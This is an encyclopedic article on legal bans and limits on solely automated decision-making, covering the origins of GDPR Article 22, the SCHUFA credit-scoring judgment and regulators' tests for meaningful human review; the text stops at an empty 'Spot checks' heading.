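# Legal bans and limits on solely automated decision-making

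## The rule against solely automated decisions and its origins

A solely automated decision is one an organisation makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, which means that nobody with the ability and authority to change the outcome assesses the case before the decision takes effect. Several legal systems forbid such decisions or attach conditions to them. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. It applies when the decision has a significant effect, which means that it changes a person's legal position or affects them about as seriously, for example through the loss of credit, work or benefits.

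Suppose a woman applies for a loan by entering her income, address and debts on a lender's website. Software compares her details with the records of earlier borrowers, scores her below the lender's cutoff and sends a refusal a few seconds later. No employee opens the file. The legal objection is that nobody who could have decided otherwise looked at her case, and that she cannot explain to anyone that, say, the unpaid debt on her record belongs to a former husband. This objection holds even if the refusal is correct. If a loan officer had read the file, thought about the debt and still refused her, the decision would not have been solely automated, even if the officer had also seen the score.

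### From a French database to the GDPR

The rule originated in a French dispute over government files. In the early 1970s, officials planned a system called SAFARI that would link public registers through a single identification number for each person. *Le Monde* reported the plan in March 1974 under a headline that, as Vitalis recalls in *Informatique et liberté*, played on the acronym to suggest a hunt for the French. The prime minister forbade ministries to link further files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

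The report of the Commission informatique et libertés (1975) recorded few actual harms, but the commission's members were worried about future ones. They were troubled by computers' reputation for never being wrong. A computer can detect a contradiction in the data but won't detect a false premise or a slanted inference, and its results still carry an authority that the people who use them have every interest in invoking. In one of the commission's examples, which is close to the loan case, a business owner is refused credit after a computer has processed his data, using a program he does not know and data he could not check. The commission accepted the use of computers to prepare decisions if a person then exercised real judgement, and it regarded payroll and similar routines, which apply precise rules to objective data, as harmless. But it considered relying entirely on a computer to assess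 human situations a *démission*, an abdication.

The government's bill of August 1976 covered only courts and public administrations. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), Parliament extended it to private bodies on the basis of a parliamentary report whose author had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States. The report warned that decisions might lose their humane character and that officials might avoid responsibility when faced with the computer, but it conceded that human decisions were fallible too.

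The resulting act became law in January 1978, and its final text is printed as the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, no court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could be based on an automated profile of the person, and no administrative or private decision of that kind could be based *solely* on one. A judge therefore could not use a computed profile as a basis for such a ruling at all, while a bank or a benefits office could if it also based its decision on something else. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them. The act also created the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), an early data protection authority. Such authorities are national regulators, independent of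 ministers, that investigate breaches of data protection law and can now also fine the organisations responsible.

For more than a decade, few other laws contained a rule like the French one. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first treaty on data protection, did not cover automated decisions. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive that included a general prohibition on them. The European Parliament wanted exceptions where the person consented or had a contract with the organisation. In its 1992 redraft, the Commission rejected the exception for consent, arguing that consent protects nobody when the two sides are unequal, as an employer and a job-seeker are. It accepted an exception for contracts, and its terms addressed the loan case almost exactly. A lender could let software approve loans without human involvement, but after a negative score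 it had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by withholding its final answer until a person had studied the case.

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) calls Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 directive a "qualified right". The article applied to decisions based on an automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, and its exceptions held only if the organisation protected the person's legitimate interests. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, so every member state acquired such a rule, but some treated Article 15 as a prohibition and others as a right that a person had to invoke.

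When the EU replaced the directive with the GDPR, adopted in 2016, Parliament sought a stricter rule. Djeffal reports that its draft would have covered significant decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final text kept only "solely". Parliament's version would have covered a loan officer who glances at each file and follows the score nearly every time, whereas under Article 22 the outcome depends on whether her involvement was meaningful. The GDPR also allows an exception for explicit consent, which the Commission had rejected in 1992 for reasons that still apply to job-seekers.

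Djeffal sees this history as a steady move from a general prohibition, written when the machines it covered hardly existed, towards a rule that separates lawful uses from unlawful ones. That seems right for the exceptions, but the core of the rule has changed much less.

### The reasons its drafters gave

Scholars often explain the rule by human dignity. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, traces dignity's role in European law on automated decisions, and Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, find in the GDPR the principle that human beings should take priority over machines and, ultimately, over economic efficiency. Article 1 of the French act of 1978 similarly forbids computing to harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. The Council of Europe later wrote dignity into the preamble of its modernised convention, as *The GDPR and Automated Individual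 Decision-Making* points out. The argument from dignity is no weaker if the software turns out to be more accurate than the loan officer, since the wrong lies in treating a person as a case for a machine to settle. But it gives an organisation little guidance on practical questions, such as how long an officer must spend on each application.

A more practical reason for the rule is to let people contest decisions. In 1990 the European Commission argued that large institutions hold extensive profiles of individuals, and that people lose any influence over decisions when an institution looks only at their "data shadow". The French commission had already asked that people be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers, and that organisations keep both the data and a record of the processing for later checks. To contest a decision, people need someone who will listen and some knowledge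 of the grounds. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) recounts that in March 2022 the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna, a bank that automates credit decisions, over its privacy notice. The notice listed the types of data Klarna used but left out the circumstances that always led to a refusal, so an applicant with only that list would not know what to dispute.

Another fear was that officials would defer to machines. The Commission wrote in 1992 that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. In 1975, the Commission informatique et libertés had described how this happens within an office. An official who cannot examine how a model works has only common sense with which to challenge its impressive figures, so power passes unnoticed to the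 specialists who built it. Psychologists now use the term "automation bias" for the underlying tendency to trust a system's output more than its accuracy warrants.

This last reason is in tension with the rule it supports. The drafters feared that people would defer to the machine, yet their rule relies on a person to check it. If officials defer as readily as the Commission supposed, requiring them to review the software's outputs may produce only rubber-stamping, the approval of outputs that nobody has assessed. The arguments from dignity and contestation have the same weakness, because an applicant gains little from a listener who always agrees with the score. Whether reviewers catch errors has to be tested by experiment, and the drafters had no experiments to draw on.

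### Controllers, profiling and the timing of review

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data and is responsible for that processing. In the loan case the controller is the lender, even if it bought the scoring software from someone else. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. It produces the applicant's score, which is separate from the decision to refuse the loan. Profiling and automated decisions can each occur without the other. If a loan officer weighs the score along with the rest of the file, the lender has used profiling but has not made the decision automatically. When a cash machine declines a withdrawal because the customer has reached her limit, the decision is automated but involves no profiling. The Commission used this example in 1992 to illustrate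 decisions that its draft would not restrict.

Human review can come before or after a decision takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes reviewers by what happens if they do nothing. A reviewer is a gate if no decision goes out without her approval, and a switch if the process runs by default but she can step in. This distinction does not match timing exactly, since an employee with an hour to veto each refusal is a switch who acts beforehand. Review can also come before a decision takes effect even if hours have passed since the software prepared it. For example, if a lender's software prepares refusals overnight and releases them only once an officer has gone through the batch, she has reviewed them beforehand.

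Review afterwards usually takes the form of human intervention on request, in which a reviewer looks at a refusal because the applicant asked. This takes far less labor than reviewing every case before the refusal takes effect. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a day and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing every case beforehand would occupy about 104 people working eight-hour days. If one applicant in a hundred asks for review afterwards, a single reviewer can nearly keep up. However, applicants who do not ask get no review, and Mike notes that the burden of a rule that protected only those who objected would fall hardest on the people least equipped to carry it.

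### Four legal designs

Legislators have turned these concerns into law in four ways.

A ban with exceptions forbids solely automated decisions unless the controller can show that a listed exception applies. Article 22 GDPR is the leading example. On Mike's reading, the Court of Justice of the European Union made clear in *SCHUFA*, its December 2023 decision on credit scores, that the ban applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

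Permission with safeguards lets an organisation automate decisions but gives the person affected certain protections. The modernised Convention 108 of 2018, as quoted by Djeffal, entitles people not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". The decision may therefore stand if someone has considered the person's views.

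A duty to build and staff oversight applies to the system and its operators rather than to each decision. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (the party that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the party that uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. Baum and Laux consider this structurally different from Article 22's requirement, because the overseer may act as a switch and need not take part in every decision.

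Finally, some laws require a person to make certain decisions, and no safeguard makes it lawful to automate them. The 1978 French provision on court rulings is one example. It went further than most such rules by barring judges from using a computed profile in their reasoning at all.

Under all four, lawful use depends on a human who is available and able to act. A lender that relies on a contract or consent for an exception to the ban in Article 22 must still provide a human reviewer to any applicant who asks for one. Someone must consider the views that the Convention protects, a person must oversee each high-risk system, and a judge must decide in court. Appointing someone in name only is not enough for any of these roles. Besides the right place in the process, Baum and Laux say that such a person must have capacity, information and authority. A loan officer, for example, needs time to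 read the file, some explanation of why the score was low, and the power to approve the loan despite the score.

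## Which decisions Article 22 covers

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, identifies three conditions for Article 22(1) to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. If any condition is not met, the GDPR's general rules still govern the personal data, but the controller does not need an exception to automate the decision or have to provide a human reviewer under Article 22.

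### The three conditions

The GDPR does not define "decision". Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, start from Bygrave's suggestion that deciding about someone means adopting a particular attitude or stance towards them, as distinct from preparing or supporting that step. When a bank blocks a payment, the block is a decision, while the money-laundering checks that led to it may be only processing. A decision need not be a formal act. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, extends the word to "a measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

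On the second condition, Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) reports that joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities interpret "solely" as without meaningful human intervention, so rubber-stamping a decision does not take it out of Article 22. The authorities and courts have detailed tests for what is meaningful, but where a person is involved in the process can decide the question before anyone applies those tests. In summer 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, built a statistical model to award school-leaving grades to students whose education the pandemic had disrupted. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* recounts that Ofqual denied that the grades were solely automated decisions, on the grounds that teachers had produced some of the inputs. Nearly every system uses some information that a person supplied, such as the income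 a loan applicant enters, so this reading would leave Article 22 with little to cover.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, rejected that reading in its guidance on the UK's version of Article 22, which the country kept after leaving the EU and reformed in 2025. According to the ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, only entering data into a system does not count as review. In most cases, a meaningful review has to take place after the system produces its output and concern the actual outcome.

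Article 22 also covers solely automated decisions that involve no profiling, such as stopping a child benefit payment on the child's eighteenth birthday.

A legal effect is a change in someone's legal status or rights, including their rights under a contract. The authorities' examples include being refused entry to a country or denied citizenship, and the ICO adds decisions about entitlement to housing benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Palmiotto summarises the guidelines as describing decisions that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, at the extreme, exclude people or discriminate against them. Refusing someone a mortgage or a job qualifies, but most targeted advertising does not, in the authorities' view.

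The Dutch government's SyRI system produced risk reports on individuals to detect welfare fraud, and campaigners argued in court that submitting such a report was an automated decision. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that in 2020 the Hague District Court agreed that a report had a significant effect on the person, though no legal effect. The court did not rule on whether the reports met the full definition in Article 22, because it only needed to test the SyRI legislation against the European Convention on Human Rights.

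For systems that rank people, Mike distinguishes between passing someone over once and changing their standing. On this view, a driver who misses one ride because the software offered it to someone nearer has not suffered a significant effect. If the software flags her account or lowers her ranking, it affects which jobs she will get later, and Article 22 applies. Mike would also consider minor automated steps together when their combined effect is on a person's livelihood, credit or access to services.

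Favourable decisions can meet the third condition too. The EU's directive on data processing for law enforcement restricts automated decisions with "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 doesn't include the word "adverse". Palmiotto reports that Binns and Veale inferred from this difference, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), that the GDPR covers both favourable and adverse decisions if they are significant. For instance, Norway's immigration directorate automatically approves some citizenship applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers. The automated approvals clearly have a legal effect, although few people will want to contest them.

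### A right or a prohibition

Until December 2023, lawyers disagreed about what happens when a decision meets all three conditions and nobody objects. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. A minority of scholars, among them Tosoni and Thouvenin, concluded that people had to invoke this right, as they do the right to see their data, so a lender could automate its refusals until someone objected. Most scholars and the data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition that applied even if nobody objected.

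The answer mattered because a right that people must invoke does little for those who never learn that software refused them. The text also fits reading Article 22 as a ban better than the word "right" suggests. One exception allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent, and a controller would hardly need that consent if it could automate freely until someone objected.

The Court of Justice settled the dispute in a single paragraph of *SCHUFA*. It held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be infringed even if the person affected does not invoke it. Advocate General Pikamäe, an independent adviser to the judges, had recommended this reading in *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (2023). The Court added that Article 22(2), read with Recital 71, authorises solely automated decisions only in the cases it lists. The formal answer at the end of the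 judgment does not mention a prohibition, but the reasoning depends on one, since SCHUFA would automatically be in breach if no valid exception covered its scores. The controller therefore has to justify the automation even if no applicant has complained.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about consumers' creditworthiness to banks and other clients. It computes a score that estimates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To do this, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the others have.

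A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, 85.96% (Genicot 2023, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and added that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether computing the score was itself an automated decision.

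Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller that made it. OQ could therefore demand this information from SCHUFA only if SCHUFA had made such a decision about her.

The company could plausibly argue that its score only prepares a decision that the bank alone can make. The company grants no loans and has no contract with the people it scores, and a bank is free to lend to someone with a low score.

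The Court of Justice examined the three conditions and rejected the argument. Because the GDPR does not define "decision" and Recital 71 includes measures, the Court considered the word broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. The second condition was met because SCHUFA computed the score automatically and scoring is profiling. The third depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a client that "draws strongly" on it, and had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the person significantly, and the Court concluded that computing it was itself a decision.

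Genicot remarks that the Court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions. Nobody doubted that a refusal of credit matters to people, and whether the score settles the outcome is a question about who decides. The swap affects how human involvement is assessed. Under the second condition, the judges considered only how SCHUFA had produced the score. They considered what the bank's employees did with it under the third, as evidence of how much the score mattered.

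The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision under Article 22, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank might have to explain it but would be unable to, because a bank generally does not know how the bureau weighs its data. The Court saw a risk that companies could circumvent Article 22 in this way whenever three parties were involved.

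The ruling limits credit scoring but does not ban it outright. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes scoring as prohibited in principle "in so far as" SCHUFA's clients give it a determining role in granting credit, and even then an exception may permit it. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a provision of German data protection law supplied such an exception. They had already doubted that it did, because the provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

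### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The Court described the lender's reliance on the score in several ways. The lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays "a determining role", and a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". None of these expressions sets a threshold. The first two describe the score's influence on the lender, while the third describes how often a low score leads to refusal. The judges did not need to choose between them because the Wiesbaden court's finding satisfied all three. Palmiotto considers *SCHUFA* a clear-cut case for this reason and expects "a determining role" to be harder to apply elsewhere.

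Suppose a bank's loan officers read every file carefully and still refuse 95 out of every 100 applicants with low scores. They may be deferring to the score, or they may have found in the files the same unpaid debts that lowered it, and the refusal rate would be the same either way. If that rate is enough for Article 22 to apply, the bureau makes automated decisions even when the bank's officers consider each case carefully. If it isn't, someone must establish how the officers reason, which the bureau cannot observe and an applicant can hardly prove. The phrase "draws strongly" is a reason to look at the officers' reasoning, but the only evidence the Court cited was the refusal rate.

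Another difficulty, according to Genicot, is that whether a score is a decision depends on how the bureau's client uses it. If one bank refuses everybody below a certain score and another treats the score as one factor among several, the bureau has made a decision in the first case but not in the second, even if both banks received the same score. Employers and insurers may buy the score too. Yet the GDPR requires the bureau to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the score.

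Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose people's scores and the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would be simpler for everyone, but it would also cover scores on which no lender relied, and it is hard to see how those significantly affect anybody.

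A broad reading of "decision" could also make the word "solely" redundant if it covered every output that helps a person decide. Davis and Schwemer raised this objection to their own proposal, published a few months before the *SCHUFA* judgment, that a recommendation can be a decision if it leads to a particular result for an individual. Their example was a search tool that finds similar earlier cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. *SCHUFA* avoids the problem only if "strongly" excludes ordinary advice. A loose reading of "strongly" would bring back much of the European Parliament's failed proposal to cover "predominantly" automated decisions.

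### Decisions made in stages

In *SCHUFA*, two companies shared the process. A single organisation can also divide a process by having software sort people first and showing its employees only some of the cases. Binns and Veale identified five complications in such arrangements and doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

An organisation may involve people in its decisions generally and still leave them out for a particular group. The EU designed ETIAS, its travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa, to do this. Palmiotto explains that under the ETIAS rules, software grants the authorisation if its checks against databases and risk indicators find nothing, and national officials handle every application that produces a hit. Every refusal therefore involves a person. A lender that automates its refusals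 does the reverse. It seems right to examine each person's own case when deciding whether Article 22 applies, because the right belongs to individuals and an applicant gains nothing from the attention an officer gave to someone else's file.

Binns and Veale also ask where in the process the decision is made. The ICO tells organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. The test in *SCHUFA* is similar, although the ICO's "overwhelmingly" sounds more demanding than the court's "strongly".

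Another question is whether a potential significant effect is enough for Article 22 to apply. Software that screens all applicants could refuse any of them, but most pass. If potential effects count, the software has made a significant decision about everyone it screened, rather than only about those it refused.

The remaining two complications concern what happens before a person gets involved. An early automated step can rule out results that an employee could otherwise have chosen. For example, a bank adviser may talk to a customer for an hour but offer only the interest rates the software shows her. Hildebrandt (2022), reviewing the article for Jotwell, gives the related example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay, which may inform decisions on insurance or housing. She wrote, while *SCHUFA* was pending, that such an estimate fell outside Article 22 because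 a person makes the final decision. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, Article 22 now covers the estimate if that person draws strongly on it.

An early step can also affect a final decision without settling it. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level determined how closely officers examined an application. When two campaign groups challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case. An officer who looks harder at some applications will probably find more reasons to refuse them, even if she judges each reason fairly. Under *SCHUFA*, a court could treat the risk level as a decision only if officers drew strongly on it, but a tool can do a good deal of harm by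 directing officers' attention even when they don't rely on it that heavily.

### A worked example with 1,000 loan applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, which buys a score for each from a credit bureau. The lender's software immediately refuses the 300 who score below a cutoff. Loan officers read the other 700 files, consider each score along with income and debts, and are free to decide either way. They approve 560 applications and refuse 140.

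Article 22 applies to the lender's treatment of the 300 because each refusal had a significant effect and was made without anyone assessing the file first. Officers read 70% of all applications, but they never opened these files. The article applies even though another company computed the score, since the lender chose the cutoff and the rule that turned a low score into a refusal. The lender therefore needs an exception, such as explicit consent, and if it relies on consent, it must also provide human intervention when these applicants request it. The refusals are still covered if the lender offers that review, because it comes too late to be part of the original decision.

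Article 22 also covers the bureau's scoring of the same 300 people. Every score below the cutoff led to a refusal, which goes beyond the "almost all cases" in *SCHUFA*, so on the reasoning in that case the bureau made a decision about each person when it computed the score. The bureau therefore needs its own exception, and it has to explain the logic of the score to those who ask.

The lender's final decisions on the 700 fall outside Article 22 as long as the officers' involvement is meaningful. If the officers merely approve whatever the score suggests, the 700 are in the same position as the 300. The software's initial sorting may also be covered, because it could have refused any of the 700. A decision's actual effects seem the better test here, since sending an application to an officer leaves the result open. But the authorities' guidelines refer to a decision's *potential* to affect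 people significantly, and a lawyer for one of the 700 could rely on that wording.

Whether the bureau made decisions about the 700 depends on how the officers used its scores, which can't be determined from the totals. Suppose the officers refused 96 of the 100 applicants with scores just above the cutoff, but only 44 of the 600 with higher scores. A score that leads to a refusal in about 7% of cases does not determine the outcome, so the bureau made no automated refusal decision about the 600. The refusal rate for the 100 is similar to the one in *SCHUFA*. The bureau may have made automated decisions about them, even though an officer read every file, depending on whether the rate alone is enough.

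The Wiesbaden court's finding in *SCHUFA* was about how often banks refused people with an insufficient score. This lender refused all 300 of them. The bureau might object that its score does not play a determining role at this lender, because the cutoff settled only 30% of the 1,000 applications. The cutoff also settled 68% of the 440 refusals, but neither percentage measures how often the lender refused people with an insufficient score.

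## What counts as meaningful human involvement

In the example, the loan officers' decisions on 700 applicants fall outside Article 22 only if the officers were meaningfully involved. The GDPR does not use the phrase "meaningful human involvement", so regulators have had to work out what counts as meaningful.

### Four definitions

The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic test in their joint guidelines (WP251, last revised in 2018). Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies software-generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

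Since the 2025 reform, United Kingdom legislation has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, updated on 31 March 2026, sets out five criteria for interpreting these words. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it to every person's case.

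The most detailed treatment is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft on which the Dutch data protection authority consulted in March 2025. It consists largely of questions and examples for people who design a review process. The authority published the final version in July and applied it to the Dutch tax administration about two weeks later in its *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter. An employee needs access to all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the person concerned could add. The employee must be competent to take the decision, understand in outline how the system reaches its output, and be able to go against the algorithm, and do so when necessary.

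California's definition is the only one of the four with the force of law. It appears in regulations that the state's privacy agency finalised in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The person involved must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a business meets all three requirements, its software is not "automated decisionmaking technology", and the state's opt-out and appeal rules for such technology do not apply.

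| | EU guidelines (WP251) | ICO draft, 2026 | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025 | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Able to go against the algorithm, and does so when necessary | To make or change the decision on the basis of the reviewer's own analysis |
| Competence | Required, with little detail | Training to understand logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Able to take the decision; understands the system in outline | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
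| Information | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | All relevant data, including what the person could add, and individual circumstances | The output and any other relevant information |
| Timing | No explicit deadline | Before the organisation applies the decision to the person | Before any legal or significant effect | No explicit deadline |
| Records | Degree and stage of involvement, in the impact assessment | How the person was involved | Written policy and monitoring | Not part of the definition |

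The ICO, the Dutch authority, the EU guidelines and the California regulations all require a reviewer who can change the outcome. They differ more on what the reviewer must consider, which could matter to a loan applicant whose record contains her former husband's debt. Under the ICO's criterion, a loan officer who confirms that the debt is on the record and that the software read it correctly has arguably considered the data on which the decision was based. The Dutch authority expects the officer to also have access to what the applicant could tell him, so he must have some way to learn whose debt it was. The EU guidelines and the California regulations also suggest this broader review, because they refer to all relevant data or information.

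The ICO is the most explicit about timing, requiring involvement before the organisation applies the decision and while the reviewer can still change it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax administration much the same, rejecting the idea that profiling taxpayers is permissible if a person steps in after the decision. California's wording, "make or change", gives a business slightly more room to argue that a prompt correction afterwards is enough.

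Controllers need records of human involvement because they must be able to show that they complied. Under the EU guidelines, they should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in their data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks that the GDPR requires before risky processing. Practice can fall far short of this, as it did at the Dutch tax administration. The administration told the authority that it used more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than one in ten of them. It reported human involvement for over three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and it did not know about the rest. The authority replied that the administration still had to establish whether the reported involvement was meaningful.

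The legal status of such guidance is uncertain, and several respondents to the Dutch consultation asked the authority to clarify it, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The authority called the final version practical help in its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), so an organisation does not break the law merely by leaving out one of its suggestions. But the authority also warned the tax administration that a decision may count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee. Working conditions can therefore bring a decision under Article 22 even if the reviewer has every formal power.

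### Time, competence and information

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum time for a review, because a decision with slight consequences needs less time than one that ends someone's benefits. It asks organisations how long their reviewers usually take, how many cases they assess each day and whether they have to meet a target. As a warning, it cites Ben Wagner's research on moderators at a large social network, who had a few seconds to decide on each post that software had flagged. Wagner suspected that the network employed them partly to suggest human control where there was very little.

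The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends that each reviewer have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The EDPS offers the checklist as a self-assessment and not as a test of compliance, but it is useful to check which kind of quota reviewers have, because a maximum protects their time, unlike a daily minimum, which hurries them.

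Extra time does little to help a reviewer who does not understand the system. The Dutch draft points out that a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would have to redo the entire assessment to weigh the algorithm's output. Among other things, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asks whether reviewers have a basic knowledge of statistics, know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and could make the decision without it. In a field such as medicine, one person may be unable to master both the subject and the software, so the authority suggests teams that combine the two kinds of expertise. It also cites an Austrian administrative court, which held that a controller must train and instruct its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

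A reviewer also needs information that the software lacked or could not interpret. The authority's examples include a misplaced comma that makes a normal sum so large that it looks like fraud, an address field left empty because the person has a protected address, and a warehouse employee whom the algorithm marks as an underperformer because he clocked in late after a dental appointment.

In an example from the ICO's draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. Under the Dutch standard, it would depend on whether the manager could find out the reason for the lateness, such as a dentist appointment. If she sees only the clocking-in times and can't ask about them, she can confirm little more than that the system counted correctly.

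More information is not always better. Algorithms may use hundreds or thousands of data points, which no reviewer can take in. Requesting further details can also burden the person concerned, so the Dutch authority wants training to cover when such a request is worthwhile.

### Seeing the score first

People tend to rely too heavily on the first information they receive, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who opens a file labelled "potential fraudster" reads everything in it with that label in mind. Colour can have a similar effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a red risk score may suggest that someone has committed fraud when nobody has established it. If reviewers work through a list sorted alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may also be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

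People also tend to trust a precise number over a judgement that is hard to put into words. In another of the authority's examples, an interviewer concludes from experience that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities. She begins to doubt herself when she learns that an algorithm has given him a 9 for leadership based on his cover letter, although the letter is surely weaker evidence than the interview.

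The simplest remedy is to have reviewers reach their own view before they see the algorithm's output, at least in some cases, and then compare the two. The organisation can also replace a general risk score with a description, such as "risk of burglary" or "risk of vandalism", which reviewers can check against the file. Or it can add randomly chosen people to the review queue, so that reviewers cannot assume that the algorithm selected everyone in it. However, forming an independent view takes longer than checking someone else's, and different displays may lead to different decisions about similar people.

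Explanations and confidence scores are a less certain remedy. The EDPS recommends showing outputs with plain-language reasons and a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. But reviewers may defer to a high confidence score too. An earlier EDPS report, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), noted that explanations do not necessarily help people recognise when a system is unsuited to a case, and may even make them rely on it too much, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

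### Power to disagree

A reviewer may have the authority to overturn an output but no practical way to do so. In a Dutch example, monitoring software alerts a manager by email that one of her employees is underperforming. She sees immediately that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told her how to change anything in the system. Software can also limit reviewers to "yes" or "no" where they would once have tailored a solution, such as giving a borrower in difficulty another month to pay.

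The EDPS looks for override buttons that are easy to reach and a job description that explicitly gives reviewers the power to use them. It also wants reviewers to be able to halt the entire system if they suspect a general fault. For example, a reviewer who notices that the software is refusing everyone with a hyphenated surname needs to be able to stop it, because overturning one refusal corrects only that case.

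Fear of having to justify a decision can stop staff from overriding an algorithm, even when they have the authority to do so. When Polish job centres introduced an algorithm to profile unemployed people, staff had formal authority to correct the profiles, but they learned from a handbook that the system recorded every change they made. A trainer who had helped to design the tool advised them not to make corrections, because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that they rarely went against the algorithm. According to Simmons & Simmons' summary, the EDPS also attributes this failure to excessive workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidelines.

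The EDPS recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, but this is close to what intimidated the Polish staff. The Dutch authority says reviewers should not be punished for mistakes, although the organisation must still be able to assess the quality of their work. It would also train reviewers to justify their decision whether they accept or reject an output. Requiring a justification either way seems the better safeguard, because agreeing is always less work if reviewers only have to explain disagreements.

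Reviewers may also be pressured towards one outcome. The Dutch draft describes an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers can overturn a decision to pay, but in practice they are not free to overturn a refusal.

### Spot checks

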